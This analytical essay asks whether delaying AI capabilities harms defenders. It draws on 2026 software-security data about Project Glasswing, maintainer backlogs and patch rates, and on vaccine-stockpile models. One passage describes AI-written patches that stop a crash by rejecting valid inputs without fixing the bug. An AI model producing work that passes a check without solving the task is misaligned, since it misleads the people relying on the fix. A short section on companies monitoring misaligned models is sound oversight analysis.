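A stock of uninstalled defenses is also useless if the crisis ends before anyone can install them. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity would essentially have lost once a hostile superintelligence existed, leaving no time to install them. If that is right, only defenses already in use would matter, and having fewer unused ones would not be a drawback of delaying AI. Delay would still deprive defenders of any protection that better AI could have put in place before the crisis.

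Other crises would last longer. A reader of the checklist essay imagines someone releasing a free model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a rush of attacks on organizations that have no security budget. Hospitals could install finished patches while the attacks continued, though those attacked on the first day would have little chance.

Urgency does not guarantee that people will adopt a defense, either. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, give the example of China, which kept COVID-19 largely outside its borders for about two years. Many vulnerable older people were still unvaccinated when the restrictions ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon also use a faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 to show that rushing software updates is risky. Hospitals may therefore be slow to install untested patches even during an attack.

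### Methods and finished products

A method for making defenses usually stays useful longer than the defenses themselves. A vaccine platform, for example, is a standard way of making vaccines that designers can adapt to a new virus, so it does not have to be built for a specific threat in advance. An AI model that writes and tests patches is the software equivalent.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to be able to make a vaccine against a new virus in 100 days. CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) compares this with the 326 days that COVID-19 vaccines took, and cites modeling in which the faster schedule would have saved eight million lives. The plan includes vaccine platforms, research on whole families of viruses, and networks of laboratories, trial sites and manufacturers.

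Delaying AI can weaken defenses even if the patches prepared before a crisis turn out to be useless, because better AI can help engineers make new ones faster. Suppose attackers exploit 1,200 new flaws that none of the waiting patches fix. With today's AI models, engineers can produce 100 patches a month, or 600 during the six-month crisis. With the next generation, they could produce 200 a month, or 1,200 in all, and the hospitals could install every one. Delaying that generation would therefore leave the hospitals with 600 fewer patches installed. Someone who dismisses stockpiled patches because threats are unpredictable has a stronger reason to care about how quickly engineers can make new ones.

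*Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues, 2025) models a finished vaccine used together with a method for making a new one. In the simulation, a new coronavirus spreads in a typical upper-middle-income country. Seven days after the virus is identified, health workers start giving people over 60 a stockpiled vaccine that is 75 percent effective against severe disease. A vaccine made for the new virus, 95 percent effective, arrives after 250 days. Without restrictions on daily life, the stockpile cuts deaths from 8.6 to 3.85 per 1,000 people, or about 190,000 fewer deaths in a country of 40 million.

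An imperfect vaccine can therefore save many lives while a better one is being developed. The benefit depends on the size of the stockpile and the speed of vaccination. In the model, the stockpiled vaccine alone was not enough to contain a virus that spread like the one behind COVID-19. The model is also based on the assumption that a broadly protective vaccine works in people, and better AI might help develop such a vaccine sooner.

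Defenders could prepare some methods during a delay. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends collecting data and building supporting software in advance, so that people can use AI for protection as soon as models are good enough. It adds that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it means a defense is in use before the danger arrives.

Some AI safety measures already exist but are not being used. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that a lack of ideas is not holding safety back, because AI developers do not apply basic best practices. A frightening incident might make companies adopt those practices quickly, but it would not supply reliable ways to align a much more capable system.

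### When the objection succeeds

Most capability delays would be milder than the stop and the slowdown in the table. If today's models keep supplying 100 patches a month, the hospitals have 1,800 available during the crisis, 1,200 from stock and 600 new. They would run short only if they installed more than 300 a month, however many patches the next generation of models might have added. So for interchangeable patches, the readiness objection holds only if the delay shrinks the supply or the crisis raises installation far more than tenfold.

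The argument for having defenses ready is stronger when the next model would have provided something today's models cannot, such as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses or a much faster way to repair new flaws. Even then, the crisis must last long enough for people to produce, install and use the defense, and the argument holds only if nobody can reverse the delay in time. Under these conditions, even a small chance of a crisis can make delay seriously harmful, because a defense used in one crisis may prevent as much harm as many years of ordinary protection.

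## The case that the limiting step changes over time and between defenders

The readiness objection depends on a crisis, but a delay can also harm defenders in ordinary times if their current limiting step stops limiting them before the delay ends. People who raise this objection deny that all defenders form one pipeline, that patches are interchangeable and keep their value, and that installation runs at the same rate regardless of what AI can do.

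### When the limit moves

Suppose AI models find 100 flaws a month in a hospital's patient records program. The maintainers can write 20 patches a month and the hospital's staff can install 60, so the hospital gets 20. If the maintainers hire enough engineers to write 80, the hospital gets 60, and installation becomes the limit. If the staff then learn to install 120, the hospital gets 80, and patch writing is the limit again. The rate at which AI finds flaws becomes the limit only when the maintainers can write more than 100 patches a month.

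| Situation | Flaws found | Patches maintainers can write | Patches staff can install | Patches installed | Installed if a better model found 200 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Maintainers hire engineers | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff install faster | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Maintainers hire again | 100 | 150 | 120 | 100 | 120 |

Delaying the better model costs the hospital nothing until the maintainers hire for the second time. After that, it costs 20 patches a month.

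The limiting step has already changed once in 2026. In May, a few weeks after about 50 partners began using Mythos, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the limit on software security was no longer finding vulnerabilities but verifying, disclosing and patching them. So the limiting step can change quickly, but this time it moved from work that AI had sped up to work that depends more on people. Moving it back may take longer, because a company can start a thousand more AI agents in a day, while an open-source project may need months to find and train one more maintainer.

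Better AI could bring the limit back by speeding up repair. In 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* found that defenders did not yet use AI widely to sort and repair flaws. By November 2026 the tools had become much stronger. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 250 programs with planted vulnerabilities, without telling them what the flaws were or where to look. The best agent found and repaired the flaws at the first attempt in 67 percent of cases, and the weakest in 42 percent. If a better model allowed the maintainers in the example to write 50 patches a month instead of 20, the hospital would get 30 more each month, and a delay would deprive it of them from the first month.

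Many AI patches stop a crash without fixing the bug properly. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Northwestern University test with 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model in the test stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time, but its patches passed the maintainers' own tests only about 61 percent of the time. One patch for the programming language PHP stops a crash by rejecting every unusual input, including some that PHP is supposed to accept. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The top three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97 percent of tasks, but only about half their patches also withstood related attacks and left the program's normal behavior intact. Somebody has to catch the faulty patches, so as repair gets faster, the next constraint may be checking patches rather than AI.

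Defenders can also get better repairs from the models they already have. In the Northwestern test, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the best single agent solved 198 of the 250 tasks within four attempts, while three leading agents together solved 226. Both gains would still be available during a capability delay.

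Economists disagree about a similar question for the economy as a whole. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews their work and describes models in which "weak links", tasks that are hard to improve, slow growth even after AI has automated much of the rest. In another model, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. For defense, this means AI becomes the limit only if someone keeps removing the human bottlenecks. A software maker may automate its testing within a year, but a vaccine trial still has to wait for some volunteers to catch the disease, however good the AI that designed the vaccine.

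### Slack and long lead times

A delay can be harmless at first but do harm later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a hospital group is setting up a system that tests and installs patches automatically, which will take 18 months. The patches will come from an AI model that repairs flaws reliably, which a developer needs 12 months to train and test. The group is better protected only when it has both the system and the model. If the developer starts today, the model will be ready in month 12 and will go unused for six months until the installation system is ready.

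Project managers call those six months *slack*, the time by which a task can run late without holding up the whole project. A capability delay of three months uses half the slack and costs the hospitals nothing. With a delay of 12 months, the model arrives in month 24, six months after the installation system. If *D* is the length of the delay and *s* is the slack:

time lost = max(0, *D* − *s*)

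Once the slack has run out, every further day of delay postpones protection by a day. The slack also shrinks if the hospitals finish the installation system sooner. If they finish in 14 months, only two months remain, and the same 12-month delay postpones their protection by ten months.

Knowing which step limits defense today is therefore not enough. The hospitals aren't waiting for the model in month 1, but the developer must start by month 6 to have it ready in month 18. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei's comparison with an air force that needs both planes and pilots, where hiring more pilots "doesn't help much if you're out of planes". But if new planes will arrive in a year and pilots take two years to train, an air force that closes its flying school today will lack pilots for the new planes.

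### The best 20 patches

Staff who know which flaws are most dangerous will install the patches for those flaws first, so a wider choice of patches makes the 20 they install each month more useful. The adoption reply counts those patches but leaves out how much each one helps.

Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, solves the same problem for researchers who may submit only a few of their papers for review. Give each patch a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the staff install the best *K* of *M* patches, the expected average value is:

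1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

The best 20 of 100 patches have an average value of 1 − 21/202, or 0.896. The best 20 of 200 have an average value of 1 − 21/402, or 0.948. Doubling the number of patches to choose from therefore raises the average value of the 20 installed by about 6 percent.

The gain is small because no patch can be worth more than 1 and the best 20 of 100 are already close to that. The value of real patches may vary much more. WannaCry spread through a single Windows flaw and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Microsoft had released the patch two months before the attack, and probably few other patches that spring were worth as much.

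A *Pareto distribution* describes values this unequal. If its exponent is 1.5, the share of patches worth more than *x* times the minimum is 1/*x*^1.5, so about 35 percent are worth more than twice the minimum and 3 percent more than ten times. The best 20 of 100 patches are worth 8.7 times the minimum on average, and the best 20 of 200 are worth 13.9 times. Doubling the number of available patches now raises the average value of the best 20 by about 59 percent, since 2^(2/3) is about 1.59.

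The difference between the two cases grows with the number of candidates. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) models how organizations choose projects and suggests that further candidates may add almost nothing once an organization selects only a small share of them. The model assumes evenly spread values, and Lawford's formula gives the same result under that assumption. Going from 1,000 patches to 2,000 raises the average value of those selected only from 0.990 to 0.995. With Pareto values, each doubling raises that average by about 59 percent. How much defenders lose from a delay therefore depends heavily on whether a few flaws account for most of the danger.

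Selection also makes the backlog less valuable. If staff always install the best patches first, the 240 patches waiting in the original hospital example are the ones they passed over. With Pareto values, these are worth about 1.6 times the minimum on average, compared with 8.7 times for the best 20 of each month's 100. If supply stopped completely, staff could still install 20 patches a month for a year, but those patches would be worth less than a fifth as much. A capability delay would leave supply at 100 a month, so the hospitals would miss only the rise in average value from 8.7 to 13.9.

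None of these gains is available to staff who cannot tell good patches from bad ones. If they choose at random and patch values are evenly spread, the average value of their choice is 0.5 whether there are 100 candidates or 200. Sorting patches is itself a downstream step. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the search for new drugs, in which companies screen huge numbers of molecules with laboratory tests that only partly predict what will help patients. In the model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and results in patients could offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number of molecules a company can screen. The paper offers this as one reason the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became far more efficient. Defenders might likewise gain more from sorting today's 100 patches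 well than from having 200 to sort.

Sorting is also harder for defenders than for attackers, according to the blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*. An attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a fraudulent email and throw away nineteen, whereas every false alarm takes up a defending analyst's time. Anthropic reports that when reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as high-severity or critical, they found that 91 percent were real but agreed with the rating for only 62 percent.

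A more capable model might rate flaws more accurately, in which case a delay would slow sorting as well as discovery. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a study of how groups come up with ideas, lists four things that determine how good their best ideas are: the number of ideas, their average quality, how much the quality varies, and the group's ability to recognize good ones. The hospital calculation changes only the number, so it may understate what a better model would add.

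### Browsers, hospitals and power plants

Different steps can limit different defenders at the same time. A browser maker sends updates straight to its users' computers, and a cloud provider can itself update the machines on which it runs other companies' software. Murphy and Stone use the term *leading-edge organizations* for companies that take security seriously and have the money and skill to act on it. One of them, Google, used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had it fixed before the faulty version reached the public.

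Most companies are what Murphy and Stone call *trailing-edge organizations*, which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

A single flaw can affect two groups of defenders very differently. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The repair was simple, and people who ran web servers or used browsers could install it quickly. Industrial control systems, the kind that run power plants and waterworks, also contained the faulty code, but their owners had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. This took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

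Owning the code also makes repair faster. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own programs. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source repairs, which usually depend on volunteers.

A delay could therefore harm browser users, whose supplier has no backlog, before it harms a waterworks that has not yet installed last year's patches. Murphy and Stone support the adoption reply for defenders like the waterworks, because they think the speed of writing fixes does not limit the security of most systems.

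But a hospital can depend on both kinds of pipeline. Its doctors may use a browser that updates itself and a patient records program that somebody has to update by hand. Murphy and Stone note that slow organizations benefit indirectly when their suppliers patch faster. So a delay could leave a hospital less safe even if its own staff would have installed no more patches without the delay.

### A handful of companies

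Defenses against misaligned AI have far fewer adopters. A few companies train the most capable models and run most of them on computers they control. Such a company could use a program to monitor everything its model does, without hospitals or waterworks having to install anything. Its engineers would still have to build the monitor into its products and test it, but this should take less time than updating a million of other people's computers. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot add a monitor to copies already on other people's machines.

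Unwillingness may be a bigger obstacle. A monitor uses computing power, slows answers and sometimes blocks harmless work, so a company may fear losing customers to a competitor that doesn't use one. If companies decline to use a method that works, a better model will not change their minds, so delaying that model does little harm to defense. The essay that blames a lack of political will for the neglect of basic safety practices describes such a case.

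If no reliable method exists, research is the limiting step. Anthropic was in this position with a related problem, people misusing AI. In May 2026 it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos, and that it had therefore kept such models from the public. Anthropic was willing to give up sales and could have installed safeguards on its own servers, but it had not yet developed good enough ones.

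A delay would slow this research if the researchers lack more capable AI assistants, but not if they lack colleagues, as Shavit suggested of OpenAI. They may also need to study more capable models directly, because the dangerous behavior does not appear in weaker ones. In that case, a delay would postpone both the research and the danger it is meant to prevent.

How quickly companies adopt a new method can show whether research or willingness is the limit. If they start using it within weeks of a successful trial, they were waiting for research. If they leave it unused for a year, they lack the will or the engineers to install it, and more research would not help much.

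### Whether a delay buys time

Supporters of delay can accept that the limiting step will change and argue that defenders need time to prepare for it. Before the next models arrive, hospitals could hire staff, replace old programs and practice installing urgent patches. Several open-source maintainers have already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not write patches fast enough.

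However, a hospital has the same 12 months to hire staff whether or not a new model appears in that time, so a delay helps only if it changes what happens in those months. It might spare the staff from sorting through many new findings, or lead AI companies to move engineers from research to tools for defenders. It might also hold back attackers, which would give the hospital more time before it needs the extra staff.

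Organizations often waste the time they have. Equifax, an American credit reporting company, audited its patching, found eight serious weaknesses, and did not correct them. It also spent two years on a plan to modernize its security and missed several of its main goals. In 2017 its staff overlooked one old application when they installed an urgent patch, and attackers used the unpatched flaw to steal records on about 148 million Americans. According to Murphy and Stone, companies like this tend to raise their security spending sharply only after an attack.

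This suggests the counter-reply that visible danger often leads organizations to add capacity at the downstream steps. If the next model would have frightened hospital directors into hiring staff, delaying the model also delays the hiring. Anthropic reports that Project Glasswing has already led many other organizations to examine their own code with generally available models. The company has an interest in presenting its program as a success, and it does not say how many organizations examined their code or how much they repaired.

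The counter-reply is weaker against a delay that begins now. Directors can already see the danger from what Mythos can do, and existing models would stay in use, so they do not need a stronger model to alarm them. Alarm also does not produce quick results. Murphy and Stone warn that improvements after an attack can take years, and that a wave of attacks could leave many companies competing for the same few security experts. A one-year delay in AI may not hold up hospitals that have already begun a three-year program of improvements, but it postpones the whole program by a year if only a more capable model would persuade them to begin.

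## Evidence from software security in 2026: flaws found, reported and fixed

Project Glasswing comes close to a natural test of the adoption reply. In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a model that found flaws far faster than its predecessors, and it has since published how many of the findings people reviewed, reported and fixed. Patches should rise along with discoveries if discovery is what limits defense, but if the limit is repair, reports should pile up with maintainers while the number of patches hardly rises.

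### How the program works

Anthropic started Glasswing on April 7. Its partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, search their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview, the first version of the model. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the launch that Anthropic had committed $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

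Anthropic also runs its models on *open-source* programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and by May it had scanned more than 1,000 of them. The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only this open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without announcing how they were found.

The models produce *candidates*, which are unchecked crashes or suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends candidates without this review to maintainers who have asked to see everything at once.

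On November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, or 94 percent. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, 1,862 of them after review and 3,225 without it. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws.

Anthropic overwrites these totals with each update, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, includes the figures for May 22. The two dates are 164 days apart.

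| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported and waiting for a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

Findings also wait at earlier steps. In November, about 28,000 candidates were waiting for review, and as many as 4,147 findings that the firms had confirmed were waiting for Anthropic to report them, though some of those were duplicates. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and review does limit how many checked reports it can send. For these projects as a group, though, the pace of repair limits the number of patches. Maintainers received more than six reports for every flaw they patched, so faster review would mainly have lengthened the queue for repair.

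### How long the reported flaws would take to patch

Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates, about 3.2 a day. At that rate, they would need about 3.8 years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that were waiting, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. If half of the waiting reports need no fix, the work would take 1.9 years. As in the hospital example, this is how long discovery could stop before maintainers ran out of Anthropic's reports.

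The estimate is rough, mainly because nobody knows how many of the reports need a patch. Nearly two thirds were sent without review and may include false alarms. Even the firms' 94 percent includes real bugs that a maintainer will decline to fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach the faulty code.

Duplicates are another problem. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The November figure is 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings, and that Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. The 4,458 may still include other duplicates.

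Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patch. Many of the reports are recent. By convention, a maintainer has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, so a flaw reported in October and still unpatched on November 2 was not overdue for a patch.

The patching rate could change, though so far it has been fairly steady. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patched flaws in early September, which means that maintainers patched three to four a day both before and after that date. Yet the number of reports waiting for a patch tripled between May and November. This is some evidence that maintainers' capacity to patch is fixed, and against the pattern in Cyentia's data, where organizations with more open flaws closed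 proportionally more. If that pattern held here, the number patched each day should have risen steeply, especially as the reports were reaching more than twice as many projects.

But the maintainers' total capacity is more than 3.2 a day, because they also spend their evenings and weekends on reports from other companies, independent researchers and strangers using AI agents. If these others sent fewer reports, maintainers could patch Anthropic's findings faster, and the backlog would run out sooner than the calculation implies.

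In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that have already been patched, so others could still take years.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is the program's most persistent critic. In November he published VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which he counts 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629.

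Both numbers come from Anthropic, which publishes running totals on a dashboard and keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. KIberblick compared the two and found that the dashboard's 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while the ledger lists only 217 as "fixed". The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic updates it rarely and in large batches, and reveals the details of a finding only when the disclosure period ends. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that nobody was checking the records properly.

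The larger number is probably nearer the truth. Garrity counted only 15 fixes added to the ledger between September 8 and November 2. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly 50 years to clear their existing reports, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of patches on the dashboard. The ledger total seems to depend more on how Anthropic keeps its records than on how fast maintainers work. VulnCheck has itself traced 442 CVE records, which are entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's findings. A CVE record does not prove that a patch exists, but the count suggests that 217 is low.

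Garrity also divides the number of fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which makes the program look worse than it is, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic's count puts the share of reported flaws that were patched at 12 percent, and VulnCheck's puts it at 4 percent. Either figure supports the adoption reply's claim that fixes lag far behind discovery.

The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as bugs that match another of its own findings. VulnCheck instead took them as a sign that other people find and fix flaws before Anthropic reports them. That does happen, but on a smaller scale. In September, Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so a few findings do lose their value during the delay.

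Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 recorded flaws. One of these, in the publishing program Ghost, let anyone read a website's database. Perhaps maintainers fixed the dangerous flaws in time, or attackers had easier ways in, or most of the flaws were never worth attacking. If most were never worth attacking, defenders would mainly need to know which few were.

### What the reports demand of maintainers

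Choosing those few depends on severity ratings, and the evidence on how well Claude rates severity is mixed. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same findings. In Anthropic's November data, however, the outside firms' ratings match Claude's in 88 percent of 1,868 cases.

The second comparison probably overstates the model's performance. It covers only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first, so findings whose severity the firms lowered are likely to be missing. Even among the findings in the ledger, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Maintainers also know things that Claude and the firms may not, such as whether anyone runs the program in a way that exposes the flaw.

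Reported flaws take work to check, as they did for curl, a program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings from Mythos that were labeled as confirmed. After hours of checking, only one was judged to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. By early November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had made public, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine.

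Stenberg had confirmed six of the 25 reports he had decided on, or 24 percent. If that share applied to every project, about 1,070 of the 4,458 waiting reports would need a security patch, and maintainers could write those patches in 11 months. One project can't represent all 680, but the calculation shows how much the estimate of 3.8 years depends on the quality of the reports. Stenberg still spent time on the other 76 percent, because he had to study each report before he could reject it.

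Bug reports to open-source projects had already increased before Anthropic's arrived. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that some now receive hundreds at once. The people who send them often can't answer a maintainer's questions, because an AI agent found the flaw and they don't understand it.

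Projects have responded by limiting what they accept. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how Stenberg's team stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, which anyone can help handle. Several maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

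The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all security work by its vulnerability-numbering team from September 17 to October 6. It invited other projects to do the same, and the web framework Express did. Gascón, who took part, explains in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of this work in the JavaScript world and needed the rest. No emergency occurred during the break.

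Gascón's figures also show that volunteers can do much more than they used to. The foundation's team published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly total, although it was closed for almost half the month. It has published 146 this year, compared with three in all of 2025. A record only describes a flaw and takes less work than a repair, so the number of patches may not have risen as fast. The volunteers also needed three weeks off after the surge, so their capacity can grow but has limits.

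Anthropic's help has mostly been more AI. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million for securing open-source software, all of it in credits for using Claude. Credits don't pay volunteers for their time, so where people are the bottleneck, the credits help only to the extent that Claude can do part of the repair.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the models' reports straight to projects that sign up, without Anthropic reviewing them first. This removes the queue for Anthropic's review but leaves the reviewing to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that keep up with serious reports. The service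 therefore suits defenders with spare capacity, who also have the most to lose from a delay.

### Reports that maintainers could use

GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tried sending fewer, better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

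A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security staff removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it, which took about two days per project. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, used to need 30 minutes to an hour just to understand a report, and found these reports much quicker to act on.

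Other small programs have had similar results. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier use of the same Microsoft system on the core of the Linux operating system. KIberblick runs its own scanning service, KIberschutz, and checks every finding before a maintainer sees it.

| Program | Reports sent | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
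| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's Linux reports | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

Human review explains only part of the difference. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that the outside firms had reviewed, maintainers would have fixed 34 percent of Anthropic's 1,862 reviewed reports. The small programs also chose their projects. All six projects in the GitHub pilot had received money from a GitHub security fund, and employers pay many Linux developers to work on Linux. A few dozen reports are also easier for maintainers to handle than thousands, so the same method might do worse at Anthropic's scale.

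The pilot suggests that existing models, combined with more human preparation, could produce many more repairs than maintainers now manage. This supports the adoption reply, because companies could pay for such preparation during a capability delay. But maintainers' time would still limit repairs. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on the limited time maintainers have.

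Better models have also made that work easier, which is evidence against the adoption reply. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's reports, including those no human had reviewed, were now as good as people's and sometimes better. When a report includes a working attack, an engineer can confirm the flaw at once.

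Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Stenberg's rejections show that a project's maintainers can still disagree with such judgments about many of the reports they receive. For OpenSSL, though, better models sped up a downstream step, contrary to the assumption in the simple pipeline calculation. If the models of early 2025 had still been the best available, its engineers would have had fewer useful reports and much more junk to read.

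### Where repair kept up with discovery

The clearest evidence against the adoption reply comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the AI model Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, it had found fewer than a tenth as many. Mozilla may have searched harder with the new model, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase. Still, its engineers could evidently fix ten times as many flaws, so the number they fixed had been limited by how many they found.

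Other large software makers show the same pattern less directly. By May, Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, with a false-alarm rate it considered better than human testers'. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples all come from Anthropic, which selected them and doesn't report how many of the partners' 10,000 serious findings have patches.

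Epoch AI, an outside research group, counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. The number in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos. Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product together with the patch, so much of this increase probably reflects repairs. Epoch AI warns that more people were also looking for bugs by then.

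Companies using Anthropic's scanning tool made 2,100 patches in three weeks, or about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate in the open-source program. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, not Mythos. Their patches therefore show that some defenders can adopt AI fixes quickly, but not that they needed a stronger model.

These companies and Mozilla have several advantages over a volunteer project. They pay engineers to fix flaws and can move engineers from other work when findings surge. Because they own the code, they can quickly determine whether a flaw is real and whether a fix would break something. They don't have to negotiate deadlines with an outside finder. In August, Anthropic let its business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. It still required a person to approve every patch, but that person was usually a colleague of whoever had ordered the scan.

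Whether somebody pays people to maintain a project matters more than whether its code is open. Firefox, which is in the faster group, is also open source. Funding could move some volunteer projects into that group without any new model, though a delay would then start to hurt them sooner.

### From a released patch to an installed one

None of these figures measures how many users have installed the fixes. In the GitHub pilot, maintainers had fixed 55 flaws by mid-November but had put only 14 of the fixes into an official release. The other 41 were waiting for the next version, so most users could not yet install them. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers have released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that it is in the project's code but not in any release. The 629 may therefore include unreleased patches. Anthropic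 also cautions that its count does not mean that people have widely installed the patches.

Installing a fix can take longer than writing one. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the credit rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, though these are the most urgent to fix. The figure probably describes installation, because most organizations that Moody's rates use software rather than sell it.

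Cyentia's older figure suggests an even longer wait for ordinary flaws. An organization that closes a tenth of its open flaws each month still has 73 percent of them open after three months and 28 percent after a year.

Under the convention that Anthropic follows, the finder of a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after a patch appears. An organization that takes three months to install the patch therefore spends about six weeks running a program with a flaw that attackers can look up. Most of the 271 Firefox fixes would have reached users much sooner, because the browser normally updates itself.

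### Which defenders could absorb a delay

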